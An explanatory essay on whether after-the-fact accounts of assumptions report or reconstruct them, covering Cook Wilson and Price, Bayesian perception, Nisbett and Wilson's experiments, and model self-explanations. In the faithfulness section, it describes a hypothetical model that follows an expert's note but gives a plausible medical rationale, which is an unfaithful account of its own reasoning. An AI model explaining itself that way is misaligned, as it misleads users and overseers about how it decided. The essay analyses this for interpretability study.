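# How reliable are after-the-fact accounts of what a person or an AI model assumed?

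## What does it mean to say that someone took something for granted?

People often describe, after making a judgement, what they had been assuming when they made it. A driver says after a collision that she took it for granted the other car would stop. A language model, asked why it gave an answer, produces a paragraph about what it relied on. Courts, psychologists and the engineers who test AI models can all use such accounts, but they face the same difficulty. Whoever gives the account usually knows by then how things turned out, and could work out from that what the assumption must have been, without remembering or detecting anything. About a century ago, philosophers at Oxford examined the state of mind of taking something for granted, and their example is still a good place to begin.

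### Cook Wilson's example

John Cook Wilson, professor of logic at Oxford from 1889 to 1915, based his account of taking something for granted on a case of mistaken identity. H. H. Price retells it in more detail in *Lecture 9* of the Gifford Lectures. A man sees someone walking ahead of him in the street who is tall and rather stout, with reddish hair, a dark blue overcoat and a slightly rolling gait. His friend Tom fits this description. He hurries up and does something that one would do only to a friend (according to Oxford tradition, Cook Wilson himself slapped the man on the back). When he discovers that the person is a stranger, he apologises and says that he thought it was his friend Tom.

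Price asks in what sense he thought so. "Thinking that" normally names an opinion. On the traditional theory that Price is expounding, a person reaches a reasonable opinion by wondering about a question, considering at least two possible answers, examining the evidence for each, and accepting one. The opinion involves both preference, since accepting one answer means rejecting its rivals, and confidence, which ranges from bare suspicion to complete conviction.

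Neither component is present in the street case. The only proposition that occurred to the man was "that is Tom", so he had nothing to prefer it to. He also lacked confidence in this sense, even though he did not hesitate, because such confidence comes in degrees and his state did not. He had no doubt because the question never came up, whereas someone who is completely convinced has considered the question and settled it.

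The man did, in a way, have evidence that he was seeing Tom, since he saw the coat, the hair, the build and the gait. As Price reads him, Cook Wilson replies that the man did not use these facts as evidence. A more alert observer might have used them to infer who the person probably was. This man was reminded of Tom by association, and when the thought "that is Tom" came up, he accepted it.

Cook Wilson called this state "being under an impression that". His pupil H. A. Prichard preferred "thinking without question" or "taking for granted". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Cook Wilson* (2009) traces these phrases through Prichard's writings. Prichard eventually extended the idea to all perception, holding that we see only coloured expanses and take them for objects, a view comparable to theories of perception as inference. Price's examples are more ordinary. We see a clear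 liquid in a bath and take it to be water without testing for sulphuric acid. We accept a banknote without a magnifying glass, and we believe a person who tells us it is still raining.

Association explains why Tom came to mind, but not why the man accepted the thought instead of merely entertaining it. To explain that, Price adds the doctrine of "primitive credulity", which he found in the nineteenth-century writers Alexander Bain and Walter Bagehot and says is not in Cook Wilson. According to this doctrine, the mind accepts any proposition that comes before it unless something holds it back. Suspending judgement is a skill that people acquire by being painfully wrong and lose when tired, frightened or angry. If so, people accept propositions without question by default, and we need to explain how they ever avoid doing so.

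Cook Wilson identified the state by elimination, in a passage that *Oxford Realism* (Longworth, 2024) quotes at length. The man did not act on an opinion, because someone with an opinion is aware that the evidence is insufficient, and that awareness would have stopped him from slapping anyone. Nor did he act on a conscious belief, because he would have noticed that it fell short of knowledge and held back. He did not think that he knew, either, because that would have required him to reflect and find the evidence conclusive, and any reflection would have shown that it was not. This leaves a way of holding something to be true that reflection would destroy. Each step of the argument depends on what the man would or would not have done, not on what he remembers.

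Many philosophers today would still call being under an impression a belief. In *Cook Wilson on knowledge and forms of thinking*, Longworth and Wimmer (2022) attribute this to a difference between "thin" and "thick" conceptions of belief. On the thin conception, believing something just means holding it true or treating it as true, and the man did that. Cook Wilson had a thick conception. He saw belief as a form of thinking, something the mind actively does, and he didn't count being under an impression as thinking. So how much the man claims when he says "I thought you were Tom" depends on which conception the listener applies to the word "thought".

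Price also believed that Cook Wilson had drawn the line too sharply. Even in the street, he says, the man in a sense accepts "that is Tom" because of the evidence he has. His fault is that he doesn't ask whether there might be evidence against it. There are also cases in between, such as an examiner marking a candidate's paper, or a classical scholar declaring that Virgil cannot have written a certain line, although it occurs in quite a good manuscript. Neither can produce nearly enough evidence to justify the verdict, and sometimes neither can produce any. But years of relevant experiences, which the expert can no longer recall, have shaped each verdict. As Price puts it, "One may have evidence, though one cannot give it." Such experts may also ask for time, consider several answers and pick the one that feels right, with more or less confidence, so both preference and confidence are present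 again.

A person can be confidently wrong about something without having taken it for granted. Cook Wilson was certain that non-Euclidean geometry was inconsistent, and he tried in vain to find the contradiction. Mathematicians have since proved that there is none. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy remarks that his conviction did not come from merely being under an impression. Someone who knew of his false claim and his confidence, but not of his search for a contradiction, might wrongly conclude that he had never thought to question Euclid.

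### Report and reconstruction

After mistaking someone for a friend, we might apologize by saying that we thought, believed or were sure it was our friend. Cook Wilson held that all these verbs are inaccurate. A separate doubt concerns where the sentence comes from.

The apology may be a report, meaning that the man describes his state of a moment ago as he does because he was in it. Or it may be a reconstruction that he works out afterwards from the outcome, from general knowledge or from what he has since learned. He might reason that he has just slapped a stranger, that he slaps only friends and that the stranger looks like Tom from behind, so he must have taken him for Tom. A bystander who knew Tom could reach the same conclusion.

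For the apology to be a report, he must have been in a state with the content "that is Tom", the state must have left a trace that lasted until he spoke, and the trace must have shaped his words. If he had been in a different state, such as half in doubt, he would have said something different. For the apology to be a reconstruction, his words must depend on what he has to go on afterwards, such as the slap, the overcoat and the stranger's face. If these were the same but his thoughts had been different, he would have made the same apology. Psychologists have run experiments that rely on this difference to study how people explain themselves.

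A reconstruction can be true, and in the street example it probably is. But it relies on the obvious inference from the outcome, so when that inference is wrong, a reconstruction repeats the error that a report would correct. For example, if a colleague presses the Virgil scholar for reasons and he cites metre and vocabulary, he may be putting together a respectable argument for a verdict he reached in some other way.

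One sentence can also mix the two. The philosopher H. P. Grice, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, pointed out that taking something for granted is supposed to be indistinguishable from knowledge for the person doing it. He was objecting to Cook Wilson's theory of knowledge, and asked what rules out that all our supposed knowledge is mere taking for granted. But his point also applies to the apology. If the man in the overcoat had been Tom, the observer's state would have felt the same to him, and afterwards he would have said "I knew it was you", or more likely nothing at all. He says "I thought" only because he has seen the stranger's face. So even if the part about Tom reports his state at the time, the verb's hint of error comes from later information.

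Something similar holds for "it never even occurred to me that it might be someone else", which Price offers as a natural addition. The speaker can't remember the lack of a doubt, so he has to infer it from finding no memory of one. He would say the same thing if he had briefly doubted and then forgotten. He couldn't have checked at the time either. As Longworth explains, nobody can know by reflection that he is under an impression, because the reflection would release him from it.

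Price does mention one sign that doesn't depend on the later story. A person whose opinion turns out to be false is surprised, but was aware all along that it might be. The man who slapped a stranger in the street gets a peculiar shock, almost as if the universe had let him down. The shock comes at the moment of discovery, before he starts explaining. It would still be weak evidence that he had taken something for granted, because finding out that you have slapped a stranger is a shock however you came to do it.

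A writer whose essay is in the archive Dickens Journals Online made Cook Wilson's mistake repeatedly, in a well-lit place, and later wondered how it had been possible. The writer could explain it only "by supposing" that a mind which feels sure of someone's identity at first glance stops investigating and turns to other matters. This explanation is a reconstruction, and the writer presents it as one. The writer also recalls puzzling over why the supposed old friend showed no sign of recognition, and this may well be a report of what the writer thought at the time. The writer then raises a more serious worry about juries that act on a witness's identification.

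Accounts of this sort also come from an unrepresentative set of cases. Price guesses that the person we take for an acquaintance is that acquaintance in nine cases out of ten, and that the liquid in the bath is water in 999 out of 1,000. Nobody asks why we made these assumptions when they are correct, so people mostly explain what they took for granted just after learning that it was false.

Behaviour can also depend on things that never came to mind. Price imagines that the day is a Tuesday, when Tom is nearly always away from Oxford. The greeting made sense only if Tom was in town, and the man did not consider whether he was. A tacit assumption, like this one, is something that an agent's behaviour depended on but that the agent neither stated nor considered. Elsewhere in the Gifford Lectures, Price gives the traditional test for whether a person believes something he is not currently thinking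 about, which is whether he would find himself believing it if he considered it. That test fails to detect the assumption here, because if the man had considered whether Tom was in town, he might have remembered that it was Tuesday and held back. When he says "I assumed Tom was in town", he is describing what his behaviour depended on. An observer could establish that as well as he could, and there may have been nothing in his mind to report.

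### How a language model answers and then explains

A language model computes a continuation of the text it receives. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model turns each token into a list of numbers. The lists then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer revises the list at every position in the text and can draw on information from earlier positions to do so. The list at a given layer and position is called an activation. The model uses the final layer's activation at the last position to calculate a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until the answer is complete.

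Price's description of taking for granted does not transfer neatly to how a language model generates text. A model always gives some probability to other tokens, so in one sense weighted alternatives are always present. But assigning probabilities to next words is different from wondering whether the man might be someone else. "Tacit assumption" is the safer term for models, since it requires only that the answer depended on something.

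Many models write out reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text becomes part of the input from which the model computes its answer, so it can influence the answer, but the answer may not depend on the steps written there. A post-hoc self-explanation comes after the answer. When the user asks for reasons, the model computes its explanation from an input that includes the original question, the answer and the request. Like a person who explains an assumption after learning whether it was true, the model already knows an outcome, but that outcome is its own answer, which may be wrong.

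A model's explanation can be a report rather than a reconstruction even though it comes after the answer, because the layers computing it can still draw on activations at earlier positions, including those that led to the answer. But the visible text also contains much of what the model would need to guess well, and the model has learned from human writing how people justify answers like this one. To show that an explanation is a report, one would have to change the earlier computation without changing the visible text, and find that the explanation changed to match.

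### Faithful and plausible explanations

Researchers who study models' explanations mostly ask whether an explanation correctly describes the model's process, regardless of where the explanation came from. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish two properties that earlier work had often conflated. An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and it is faithful if it accurately reflects the process that produced the model's answer.

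Suppose a model gets a medical question along with a note that an expert chose B, and answers B. Without the note it answers A, which is correct. Asked why it said B, it makes a good case based on the patient's symptoms. That explanation is plausible but unfaithful. "I followed the expert" would be closer to faithful, even if a doctor thought it a poor reason. The ground truth, meaning the facts that the evaluator holds, includes both the right answer and the note's effect on the model, but only the note's effect bears on faithfulness. The researcher Camburu draws the same distinction in a definition quoted in *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023), where faithfulness concerns how the model made its decision, not whether the explanation is a sound argument for solving the task. Plausibility doesn't depend on the right answer either. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*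 (2020) defines it as being convincing about the model's prediction, whether or not the prediction was correct.

An explanation can also be faithful without being a report. If a model correctly inferred from the visible text that the expert's note had swayed it, its explanation would be faithful even though the model had reconstructed it. An outsider who made the same inference would also give a faithful explanation.

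Jacovi and Goldberg describe a design that can produce plausible explanations that aren't faithful. Engineers attach a separate text generator to a model and train it on explanations people wrote. The generator learns to produce similar explanations, but nothing ties them to how the model decided. Jacovi and Goldberg consider this dangerous when the decision process matters, as when a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and mistakes the accompanying explanation for the model's actual reasoning.

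They also argue that human ratings cannot measure faithfulness, because people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Comparing explanations with a human answer key has a related fault, since the key reflects the evaluator's idea of what the model should have done. Even an explanation's usefulness is little evidence that it is faithful. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would do better with it, because the nicer-looking highlights go with the correct answers, but they would learn nothing about why the model chose those answers.

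Plausibility and faithfulness can still go together in practice. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) compared the two across models. GPT-4o scored each explanation's plausibility against a human-approved reference. The faithfulness measure was based on activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another run to see what changes. The two scores were positively correlated on both datasets, more strongly on one than on the other, though the sample was small. Since the comparison was between models, and larger models tended to write better explanations, the correlation gives little reason to trust any single explanation because it is convincing.

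Faithfulness is also a matter of degree. An explanation simplifies the process it describes, so it will miss something for some inputs, and Jacovi and Goldberg expect that critics will always be able to find a counterexample to strict faithfulness. They would rather ask how faithful an explanation is for a given model and task, or for a given range of inputs. By that standard, the apology in the street is fairly faithful. It includes what the man accepted but omits the overcoat, the hair and the gait that made him accept it.

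## When we say a perceiver assumed something, does that describe its processing?

The man who slapped a stranger on the back had the thought "that is Tom", but we also credit people with assumptions that never crossed their minds. Turn a photograph of the moon upside down, and many viewers will see its craters as hills. A psychologist may say that they assumed the light was coming from the top of the picture, although none of them thought about the light. This could mean that each viewer's visual system contains the information that light comes from above and uses it to work out the shapes. Or it could just summarize which pictures people see correctly and which they don't. The difference matters for after-the-fact accounts, because an account can't accurately report a processing step that didn't happen.

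### Unconscious inference

The German physicist and physiologist Hermann von Helmholtz is the best-known source of the first view. He argued in 1867 that we have direct access only to events in our nerves, and that we get from these effects to their causes by an unconscious process whose results resemble those of inference. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes that Ibn al-Haytham had the idea over 800 years earlier.

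Ludwig and Munroe (2020), in *Unconscious Inference Theories of Cognitive Achievement*, reject this idea, but they quote a full statement of it by the psychologist Irvin Rock. Rock called perception "intelligent", meaning that it rests on processes like those of thought, only fast, unconscious and wordless. One of his examples is how we perceive size. The angle an object takes up in the visual field depends on both its size and its distance, so a system that has the angle and an estimate of the distance can work out the size. Perceived size is proportional to the angle multiplied by the perceived distance, a relation psychologists call Emmert's law.

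The Ames room shows what happens when the estimate of distance is wrong. Its back wall slants away from the viewer, but the shapes of its floor, walls and windows make it look rectangular through a peephole. Suppose two people of equal height stand in the back corners, one three metres from the viewer and the other six. The farther person takes up about half the visual angle of the nearer one. Because both corners look equally distant, Emmert's law predicts that the farther person will look about half as tall, and viewers do see a striking difference in size. The usual explanation is that they assume the room is rectangular. On a view like Rock's, the visual system uses this assumption as a premise to compute the distances.

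If there is such a premise, the viewer can't drop it at will. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, arrowheads make two equal lines look unequal, even to people who have measured them. The encyclopedia also says these visual inferences take between a tenth and a third of a second and happen before the viewer is aware of what there is to see. So "the viewer assumed" is already imprecise. On Rock's account, the visual system would be using the premise, whatever the viewer knows.

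### An assumption as a prior probability

Bayesian models of perception give the word "assumption" a more exact meaning. Take a disc that is bright at the top and dark at the bottom. Most people see it as a bump, but a dent with light coming from below would produce the same image. In a Bayesian model, the visual system starts with a prior probability for each possibility, which is the probability it has before the image arrives. "Assuming" that light comes from above means giving that direction a higher prior probability than the alternatives. Bayes' rule then combines the priors with the image:

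P(h | d) = P(d | h) × P(h) / P(d)

Here h is a hypothesis about the scene and d is the image. P(h) is the prior. The likelihood, P(d | h), is the probability of getting this image if the hypothesis is true. The posterior, P(h | d), is the probability of the hypothesis given the image. P(d) is the sum of likelihood times prior over all the hypotheses.

Suppose the prior probability is 0.8 for light from above and 0.2 for light from below, and bumps and dents are equally common in either case.

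| Hypothesis | Prior | Likelihood of a disc that is bright at the top | Likelihood × prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bump, light from above | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Bump, light from below | 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Dent, light from above | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Dent, light from below | 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |

The last column adds up to 0.5, so the posterior probability of a bump is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. The image fits the two remaining hypotheses equally well, and the preference for a bump comes entirely from the prior for the light. If the disc is turned upside down, the same calculation gives 0.8 for a dent. Some researchers think the visual system also favours convex shapes. If the prior for a bump rises to 0.6, the posterior for a bump in the upright disc rises to about 0.86, and the posterior for a dent in the inverted disc falls to about 0.73.

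The model still needs a rule that turns these probabilities into a single percept. If it always selects the more probable shape, the upright disc will look like a bump every time, and any lighting prior above 0.5 would give the same result (with bumps and dents equally common). If it selects each shape in proportion to its posterior probability, the disc will look like a bump four times out of five. Experimenters therefore have to choose a rule before they can infer the strength of the prior from people's answers.

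Even a strong prior isn't quite the same as taking something for granted, because the perceiver in this example still assigns a probability of 0.2 to light coming from below.

### A table that gives the same answers

A device that contains only a two-line table could give the same answers as a Bayesian system that always selects the more probable shape. If a disc is brighter at the top, the device prints "bump", and if it is brighter at the bottom, it prints "dent". The table contains no probabilities, and nothing in it stands for light. An engineer who saw the device fail on a dent lit from below might still say that it assumed the light came from above. That would be a good explanation of why the table usually works and why it failed this time, but it wouldn't describe anything that happened inside the device.

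Instrumentalists treat a Bayesian model of the mind as a tool for predicting what people will see, and its priors as parts of that tool. Realists believe that the priors in a successful model correspond, at least roughly, to states of the perceiver.

The philosopher Ned Block supports instrumentalism with an experiment on pea plants. Rescorla (2025) describes the argument in *Bayesian Models of the Mind* and then criticises it. The experimenters divided each plant's roots between two pots with the same average level of nutrients, steady in one pot and variable in the other. When the average was high, the plants grew more roots in the steady pot. When it was low, they grew more in the variable one. Decision theory can recommend this pattern of avoiding risk in good conditions and taking risks in bad ones. But peas have no nervous system, so Block thinks we can be fairly sure that they don't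 represent averages or uncertainty. Evolution may also have given our visual systems sensible habits without their representing these things.

Orlandi, in *Bayesian Perception Is Ecological Perception*, accepts that something in the brain plays the role of a Bayesian prior, but considers it a mere bias. The bias could be a connection that makes activity in one group of neurons more likely to set off activity in another. If we call that an assumption, then "pretty much everything that acts to regiment a system" qualifies, including whatever makes a plant respond to light or a sea slug retract. Bayesian models also fit the activity of retinal cells in salamanders and rabbits, and Orlandi doubts that these cells are testing hypotheses.

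Orlandi also gives more specific reasons. The lighting prior seems to operate only within perception, while people can use a belief for many purposes, and argument doesn't change the prior. The environment may also explain more than Bayesians admit. If images that are bright at the top usually come from convex things, a visual system can treat them as convex without containing any information about why the two go together.

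Ludwig and Munroe object mainly to the word "inference". They adopt the philosopher Paul Boghossian's condition that whoever makes an inference must take the premises to support the conclusion and draw the conclusion for that reason. A person looking into the Ames room does not do this. If the visual system does it instead, it must have beliefs, along with concepts such as angle, distance and multiplication. Young children and animals see sizes without having these concepts, and there is no sign that the visual system can use them for anything else. Theorists do have these concepts, and Ludwig and Munroe suspect that they project their own reasoning onto the visual system, as though it were "a vision scientist with tunnel vision".

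They also argue that if we explain seeing by reasoning in some subsystem, we have to explain how the subsystem reasons. Either it contains a further reasoner, and so on without end, or at some level a mechanism does the job without reasoning. In the second case, they say, we could have appealed to such a mechanism at the start. But a mechanism at a lower level doesn't seem to rule out reasoning at a higher one. An engineer can explain how a chess program searches for moves by describing the chips it runs on, and it is still true and informative to say that the program searches for moves.

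However, Ludwig and Munroe don't think the visual system is a lookup table. They allow that its processing may have the same structure as an inference, and they recommend talking about inference as a way to find mechanisms and predict illusions. But they deny that the steps have the meanings a theorist gives them.

### What realists reply

Rescorla grants that a lookup table, or a system that had learned its responses from rewards, could imitate Bayesian inference. But he thinks this possibility counts for little until someone turns it into a detailed rival model, just as it counts for little that the universe might only behave as if it contained subatomic particles. One of his examples of a successful model comes from Weiss, Simoncelli and Adelson, who proposed that the visual system has a prior favouring slow speeds. When a moving pattern has low contrast, the image gives less precise information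 about its speed, so the prior has more influence and the pattern seems slower. The same prior explains several other illusions of motion. Nobody has even suggested what the priors might be in the case of the peas.

Others doubt that this confidence in Bayesian models is justified. Colombo, Elkin and Hartmann (2018), in *Being Realist about Bayes, and the Predictive Processing Theory of Mind*, argue that the Bayesian approach is no simpler, more unifying or more rational than its alternatives. If they are right, Rescorla loses much of his reason for believing in the priors. Jones and Love (2011) complained that much Bayesian research tries to explain behaviour from rational principles alone and leaves out mechanisms, as behaviourism did. Researchers who build such models may not intend the priors to describe processing. However, leaving out the mechanism doesn't make a model a fiction. Williams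 and Drayson argue that whether a model describes mechanisms is a separate question from whether to interpret it realistically.

Kiefer's (2017) *Literal Perceptual Inference* goes further and defends the word "inference", which Ludwig and Munroe reject. On this account, inference means revising one's view to make it more coherent, in a way that tends to preserve truth. It needn't be conscious. People sometimes give up on a problem, take a nap and wake with the solution, and the obvious explanation is that they kept reasoning while asleep.

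To show how a brain might do this, Kiefer describes a network that Hinton and Sejnowski proposed in 1983. Each unit in the network stands for a proposition and is either on (true) or off (false). The probability that it is on is

P(on) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

where x is a constant belonging to the unit plus the weighted signals it receives from other units. This has the same form as Bayes' rule if the constant is the logarithm of the prior odds, and if each weight is the logarithm of how many times likelier a piece of evidence is when the proposition is true than when it is false.

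For the disc, let one unit stand for "bump" and let a bright top be the evidence. Bumps and dents are equally common, so the odds are 1 and the constant is 0. A bright top has a probability of 0.8 with a bump and 0.2 with a dent, so it is four times as likely with a bump. The "assumption" about light is represented by the weight of a single connection, which is the natural logarithm of 4, or about 1.39. Putting this weight into the formula gives 0.8, as before.

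Orlandi's example of a mere bias is also a connection between neurons. Kiefer and Orlandi could therefore agree about every weight in a network and still disagree about whether it contained an assumption. For Kiefer, the network as a whole can work like a map, whose parts stand for things because of their places in the overall arrangement. Ludwig and Munroe answer that matching arrangements aren't enough. The cars in one row of a car park may match those in the next without representing them, and a map represents a city only because somebody uses it to get around. Jakob Hohwy, another defender of Bayesian theories, commented on Orlandi's essay that a Bayesian bias isn't a *mere* bias, because its strength reflects the evidence already gathered and because it gives way when the incoming signal is precise. An experiment on vision probably couldn't settle what counts as a representation, but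 experiments can help with the narrower question of whether the visual system has a separate, adjustable component for the direction of light.

### Retraining the prior

If one component handles the direction of light, changing that component should affect every judgement that depends on the direction. With a table that has separate entries for different images and tasks, each entry would have to be changed to get the same effect.

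Adams, Graf and Ernst (2004), in *Experience can change the 'light-from-above' prior*, found that active experience with a scene changed people's lighting prior. The change carried over to a different task, altering their judgements of how light or dark a surface was in a stimulus not used in the training.

Adams, Kerrigan and Graf (2010) describe a later experiment with such training in *Efficient Visual Recalibration from Either Visual or Haptic Feedback*. They first had each observer judge shaded discs at 24 orientations, and from the answers estimated the direction from which that observer's visual system "expected" light. The observers then felt virtual discs through a device that pushed back against the finger. The discs' shapes were chosen to fit a light source 30 degrees to one side of the estimated direction, so some discs that looked like bumps felt like dents. When the observers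 later judged discs by sight alone, their answers had shifted towards the new direction. The shift was still present in the laboratory several days later, even though light mostly comes from above in the world where they had spent the intervening time. Adams and colleagues took this as a sign that the learning was tied to the laboratory.

A second group had more information than the first but learned much less. These observers could feel the discs and also see their true depth with both eyes from the start of each trial. A third group couldn't touch anything and saw the true depth only intermittently, on the same schedule as the first group's touches, but learned as much as the first group. Learning seemed to depend on seeing the wrong shape first and then having to correct it, which Adams and colleagues call the "oops" factor. They compare the second group's result to blocking, an effect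 in conditioning experiments where an established signal prevents learning about a new one.

Transfer also has limits. Champion and Adams (2007), in *Modification of the convexity prior but not the light-from-above prior*, gave people similar training. The new lighting direction was evident in their shape judgments but not in a visual search task, where they had to find a target among other shaded objects.

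The transfer to lightness judgements is evidence against a table with a separate entry for each kind of image, while the failure in visual search and the link to the laboratory are evidence against a single lighting prior that all of vision shares. Something in between seems more likely, perhaps several adjustable components that some tasks share.

Retraining alone doesn't decide between Rescorla and Orlandi, though. Orlandi expects biases to resist argument but to change with conditioning, and touching a dent that looks like a bump could well be a kind of conditioning. Block adds that a mechanism that imitates a prior might also imitate a change of prior. Rescorla replies that someone would have to build a model to show this, and he has stronger evidence from experiments with almost no feedback. When people kept track of distances in a virtual environment, their estimates moved towards the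 average of the distances they had experienced, so they overestimated short ones and underestimated long ones. Rewards for correct answers can't explain this, because after a few practice trials nobody told them how they were doing. A prior that adapts to experience can explain it, but a mechanism that kept a running average of recent distances might too, and then the argument would be about whether to call that average a prior.

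### Beliefs that a question creates

Even if the visual system has a lighting prior, the person may not have had any belief about the light. A viewer who is asked "Did you assume that the light came from above?" will probably say yes, but this answer is poor evidence of an earlier belief. The philosopher Robert Audi's 1994 distinction between dispositional beliefs and dispositions to believe shows why. A dispositional belief is one that a person already holds while thinking about something else, such as a belief about where she was born. A disposition to believe is only a readiness to form a belief if the matter comes up. For example, few people have ever considered whether Helmholtz owned a mobile phone. Anyone who knows when he lived will immediately say that he didn't, and it may feel like remembering, but the question prompted a new belief.

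People can report a belief they already held and one they formed when asked with equal speed and confidence. Price's test, whether a person would find himself believing something if he considered it, works only if he can tell finding a belief from forming one, and there is little reason to think that people reliably can. It is better to look at what people do before anyone asks. *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, by Eric Schwitzgebel, uses the example of believing that there is beer in the fridge. Someone with this belief will tend to say so, but will also look in the fridge when she wants a beer and be ready to offer one to a thirsty guest. Someone who could only work out, if asked, that there must be some left over from a party might not think to offer the guest one.

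This test is less helpful for the direction of light. What people see depends on it before anyone asks, but the dependence may not involve their beliefs, which makes it a tacit assumption. Kiefer leaves open whether "light comes from above" is a dispositional belief or a "subdoxastic" state, which carries information without being a belief. That is reasonable in a theory of perception, but it isn't enough for judging the viewer's answer, which can report the assumption only if something present before the question shaped the answer.

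According to Orlandi, experimenters find a prior for light from above and slightly to the left, and people are unaware of it. A viewer who says "I assumed that the light came from above" leaves out the leftward shift. Her answer is close to the truth, but it is probably a reconstruction, because anybody familiar with the sun and ceiling lamps would give the same one.

### Why name that assumption?

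The shape of the Ames room is only one of the things that could mislead a viewer at its peephole. She would also misjudge what she saw if the peephole contained a distorting lens, if the two people were cardboard cut-outs of different sizes, or if any of indefinitely many other things were true. Yet afterwards we say that she assumed the room was rectangular, because that is what turned out to be false. According to the selection argument, such descriptions reflect how things turned out, and we can learn little from them about the viewer's processing.

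Suppose three identical viewers, each looking through one eye, receive exactly the same pattern of light. The first is looking at a bump lit from above, the second at a dent lit from below, and the third at a flat disc with the shading painted on. All three see a bump. We would say that the second viewer assumed the light came from above and that the third assumed the disc was solid, but we would say nothing about what the first assumed. Their processing was the same, so our descriptions differ only because of facts that we know and they didn't. This source of error is related to the fallacies that William James and John Dewey described.

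The selection argument correctly explains how we choose which assumptions to mention, but the ones we mention can still be real. All three viewers may have depended on the assumption that light comes from above, including the one whose assumption nobody mentions. Similarly, investigators blame a fire on faulty wiring and leave out the oxygen, but the wiring was still a cause. We can also test whether a viewer depended on a particular assumption. If changing her lighting prior changes the shapes she sees, she depended on it. Many other things she would have agreed to if asked will fail this test.

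Experimenters can also identify an assumption before it causes a mistake, so their evidence for it doesn't depend on the mistake. Adams and colleagues estimated each observer's lighting prior before the training began, and could have used those estimates to predict which discs each person would misjudge under a lamp in a given position.

The problem of selection still partly applies to Bayesian models. Orlandi points out that a modeller starts with a short list of hypotheses, such as bumps and dents, although countless others would fit the same image. She adds that the models don't explain how the visual system narrows them down. The calculation for the shaded disc gave light from below a probability of 0.2 but gave none to a flat painted disc, because that wasn't on the list. The third viewer best fits Cook Wilson's description, since she had no alternative to a solid object in mind, yet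 the model has no prior that corresponds to what she took for granted. A modeller could easily add "flat" as a hypothesis, but might not think of it until someone had mistaken a painting for a solid object.

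## Do people who explain their own behaviour report its causes?

People usually have little to say about how they came to see a shaded disc as a bump, but they readily explain why they like a colleague or chose a particular coat. The best-known argument that this readiness is misleading is Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). They argue that people explain their own behaviour by judging what would plausibly make someone act that way, and rarely consult a memory of how it came about.

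To test this, psychologists have to know the real cause without relying on what people say. They usually expose some people to a possible cause and not others, see whether the two groups behave differently, and then ask the exposed group what influenced them.

### Stockings, detergent and two cords

Nisbett and Wilson ran what looked like a consumer survey in shops and similar places. In one version, 378 passers-by compared four different nightgowns, and in another, 52 compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings. Each person picked the item they thought was the best quality and explained why. People chose the item on the far right disproportionately often, and with the stockings they preferred it to the one on the far left by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the interviewers asked about it directly, virtually everyone denied that it had mattered.

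Nisbett and Wilson found this position effect by accident, after trying and failing to influence people with the smell of the garments. They guess that shoppers hold off from choosing the first things they see. The stockings were identical, so differences in quality could not have led people to choose one pair over another.

In a second study, 81 male students memorised a list of word pairs and then did a word association task. Learning "ocean–moon", for example, was meant to make a student more likely to say "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. The list contained eight such pairs, which on average doubled the frequency of the expected answer, from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall nearly all the pairs, but they almost never mentioned the pairs as a reason for their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, that their mother used it or that they liked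 the box.

When the experimenters asked specifically about the word pairs, about a third of the students agreed that the pairs had probably had an effect. Nisbett and Wilson compared these reports with an estimate of how many students the pairs had influenced. For example, if 20 out of 100 students give the expected answer after learning a pair, and 10 out of 100 give it without learning the pair, then the pair influenced about 10 of the first hundred. For some answers, nobody reported an influence even though the pairs had influenced some students. For others, the number of students who reported an influence was more than twice the number who had probably been influenced.

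The same arithmetic makes it hard to say that any particular student was wrong. About half of those who gave the expected answer after learning the pair would have given it anyway, so an explanation such as "my mother uses Tide" may have been correct for them. Nisbett and Wilson concede that their subjects may often have been right in saying that something else mattered more than the planted cause.

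In 1931 the psychologist Norman Maier hung two cords from a ceiling, so far apart that a person holding one couldn't reach the other, and asked people to tie the ends together. The hardest solution was to fasten a weight to one cord and swing it like a pendulum. After people had been stuck for several minutes, Maier, wandering around the room, casually set a cord in motion. They typically found this solution within 45 seconds. When asked how they had found it, they said things like "It just dawned on me", and one participant, a psychology professor, described imagining monkeys swinging from trees. Even after persistent questioning, slightly less than a third mentioned the moving cord.

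Maier had also tested a useless hint, twirling a weight on a cord. The people who saw this hint before the useful one all said that it had helped them, and denied that the moving cord had played any part. Forgetting can't easily explain this, since both hints came shortly before the solution. A weight on a cord looks more like the answer than a cord that merely moves, so somebody working out the cause afterwards would pick the weight.

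People also credited causes that had no effect. Nisbett and Wilson gave 152 students a passage from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some copies left out a description of the baby's messy crib. The omission made no detectable difference to how moving the students found the passage, but 86% of those who had read the description said it had added to the impact.

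We can't tell from these studies how often people are wrong about themselves in general, because Nisbett and Wilson looked for situations in which they expected people to be wrong. They add, however, that they were bad at finding such situations. Most of the things they expected to influence people had no effect, and many that they expected to have no effect did influence people. Their predictions were no more accurate than their subjects' explanations.

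### The observer control

People who explain their own behaviour wrongly may be misremembering what happened in their minds, or reconstructing a cause without drawing on any such memory. Nisbett and Wilson tried to tell these apart with an observer control, in which outsiders explain or predict the same behaviour.

The researchers described the word-pair study to people who had not taken part, and asked how likely each pair was to affect each answer. They compared these estimates, and the subjects' own reports, with how much each pair had really changed the answers. If the subjects had remembered anything useful about how their answers came to mind, their reports should have been more accurate than the outsiders' estimates. But the reports and estimates were positively correlated with each other, and both were slightly negatively correlated with the real effects.

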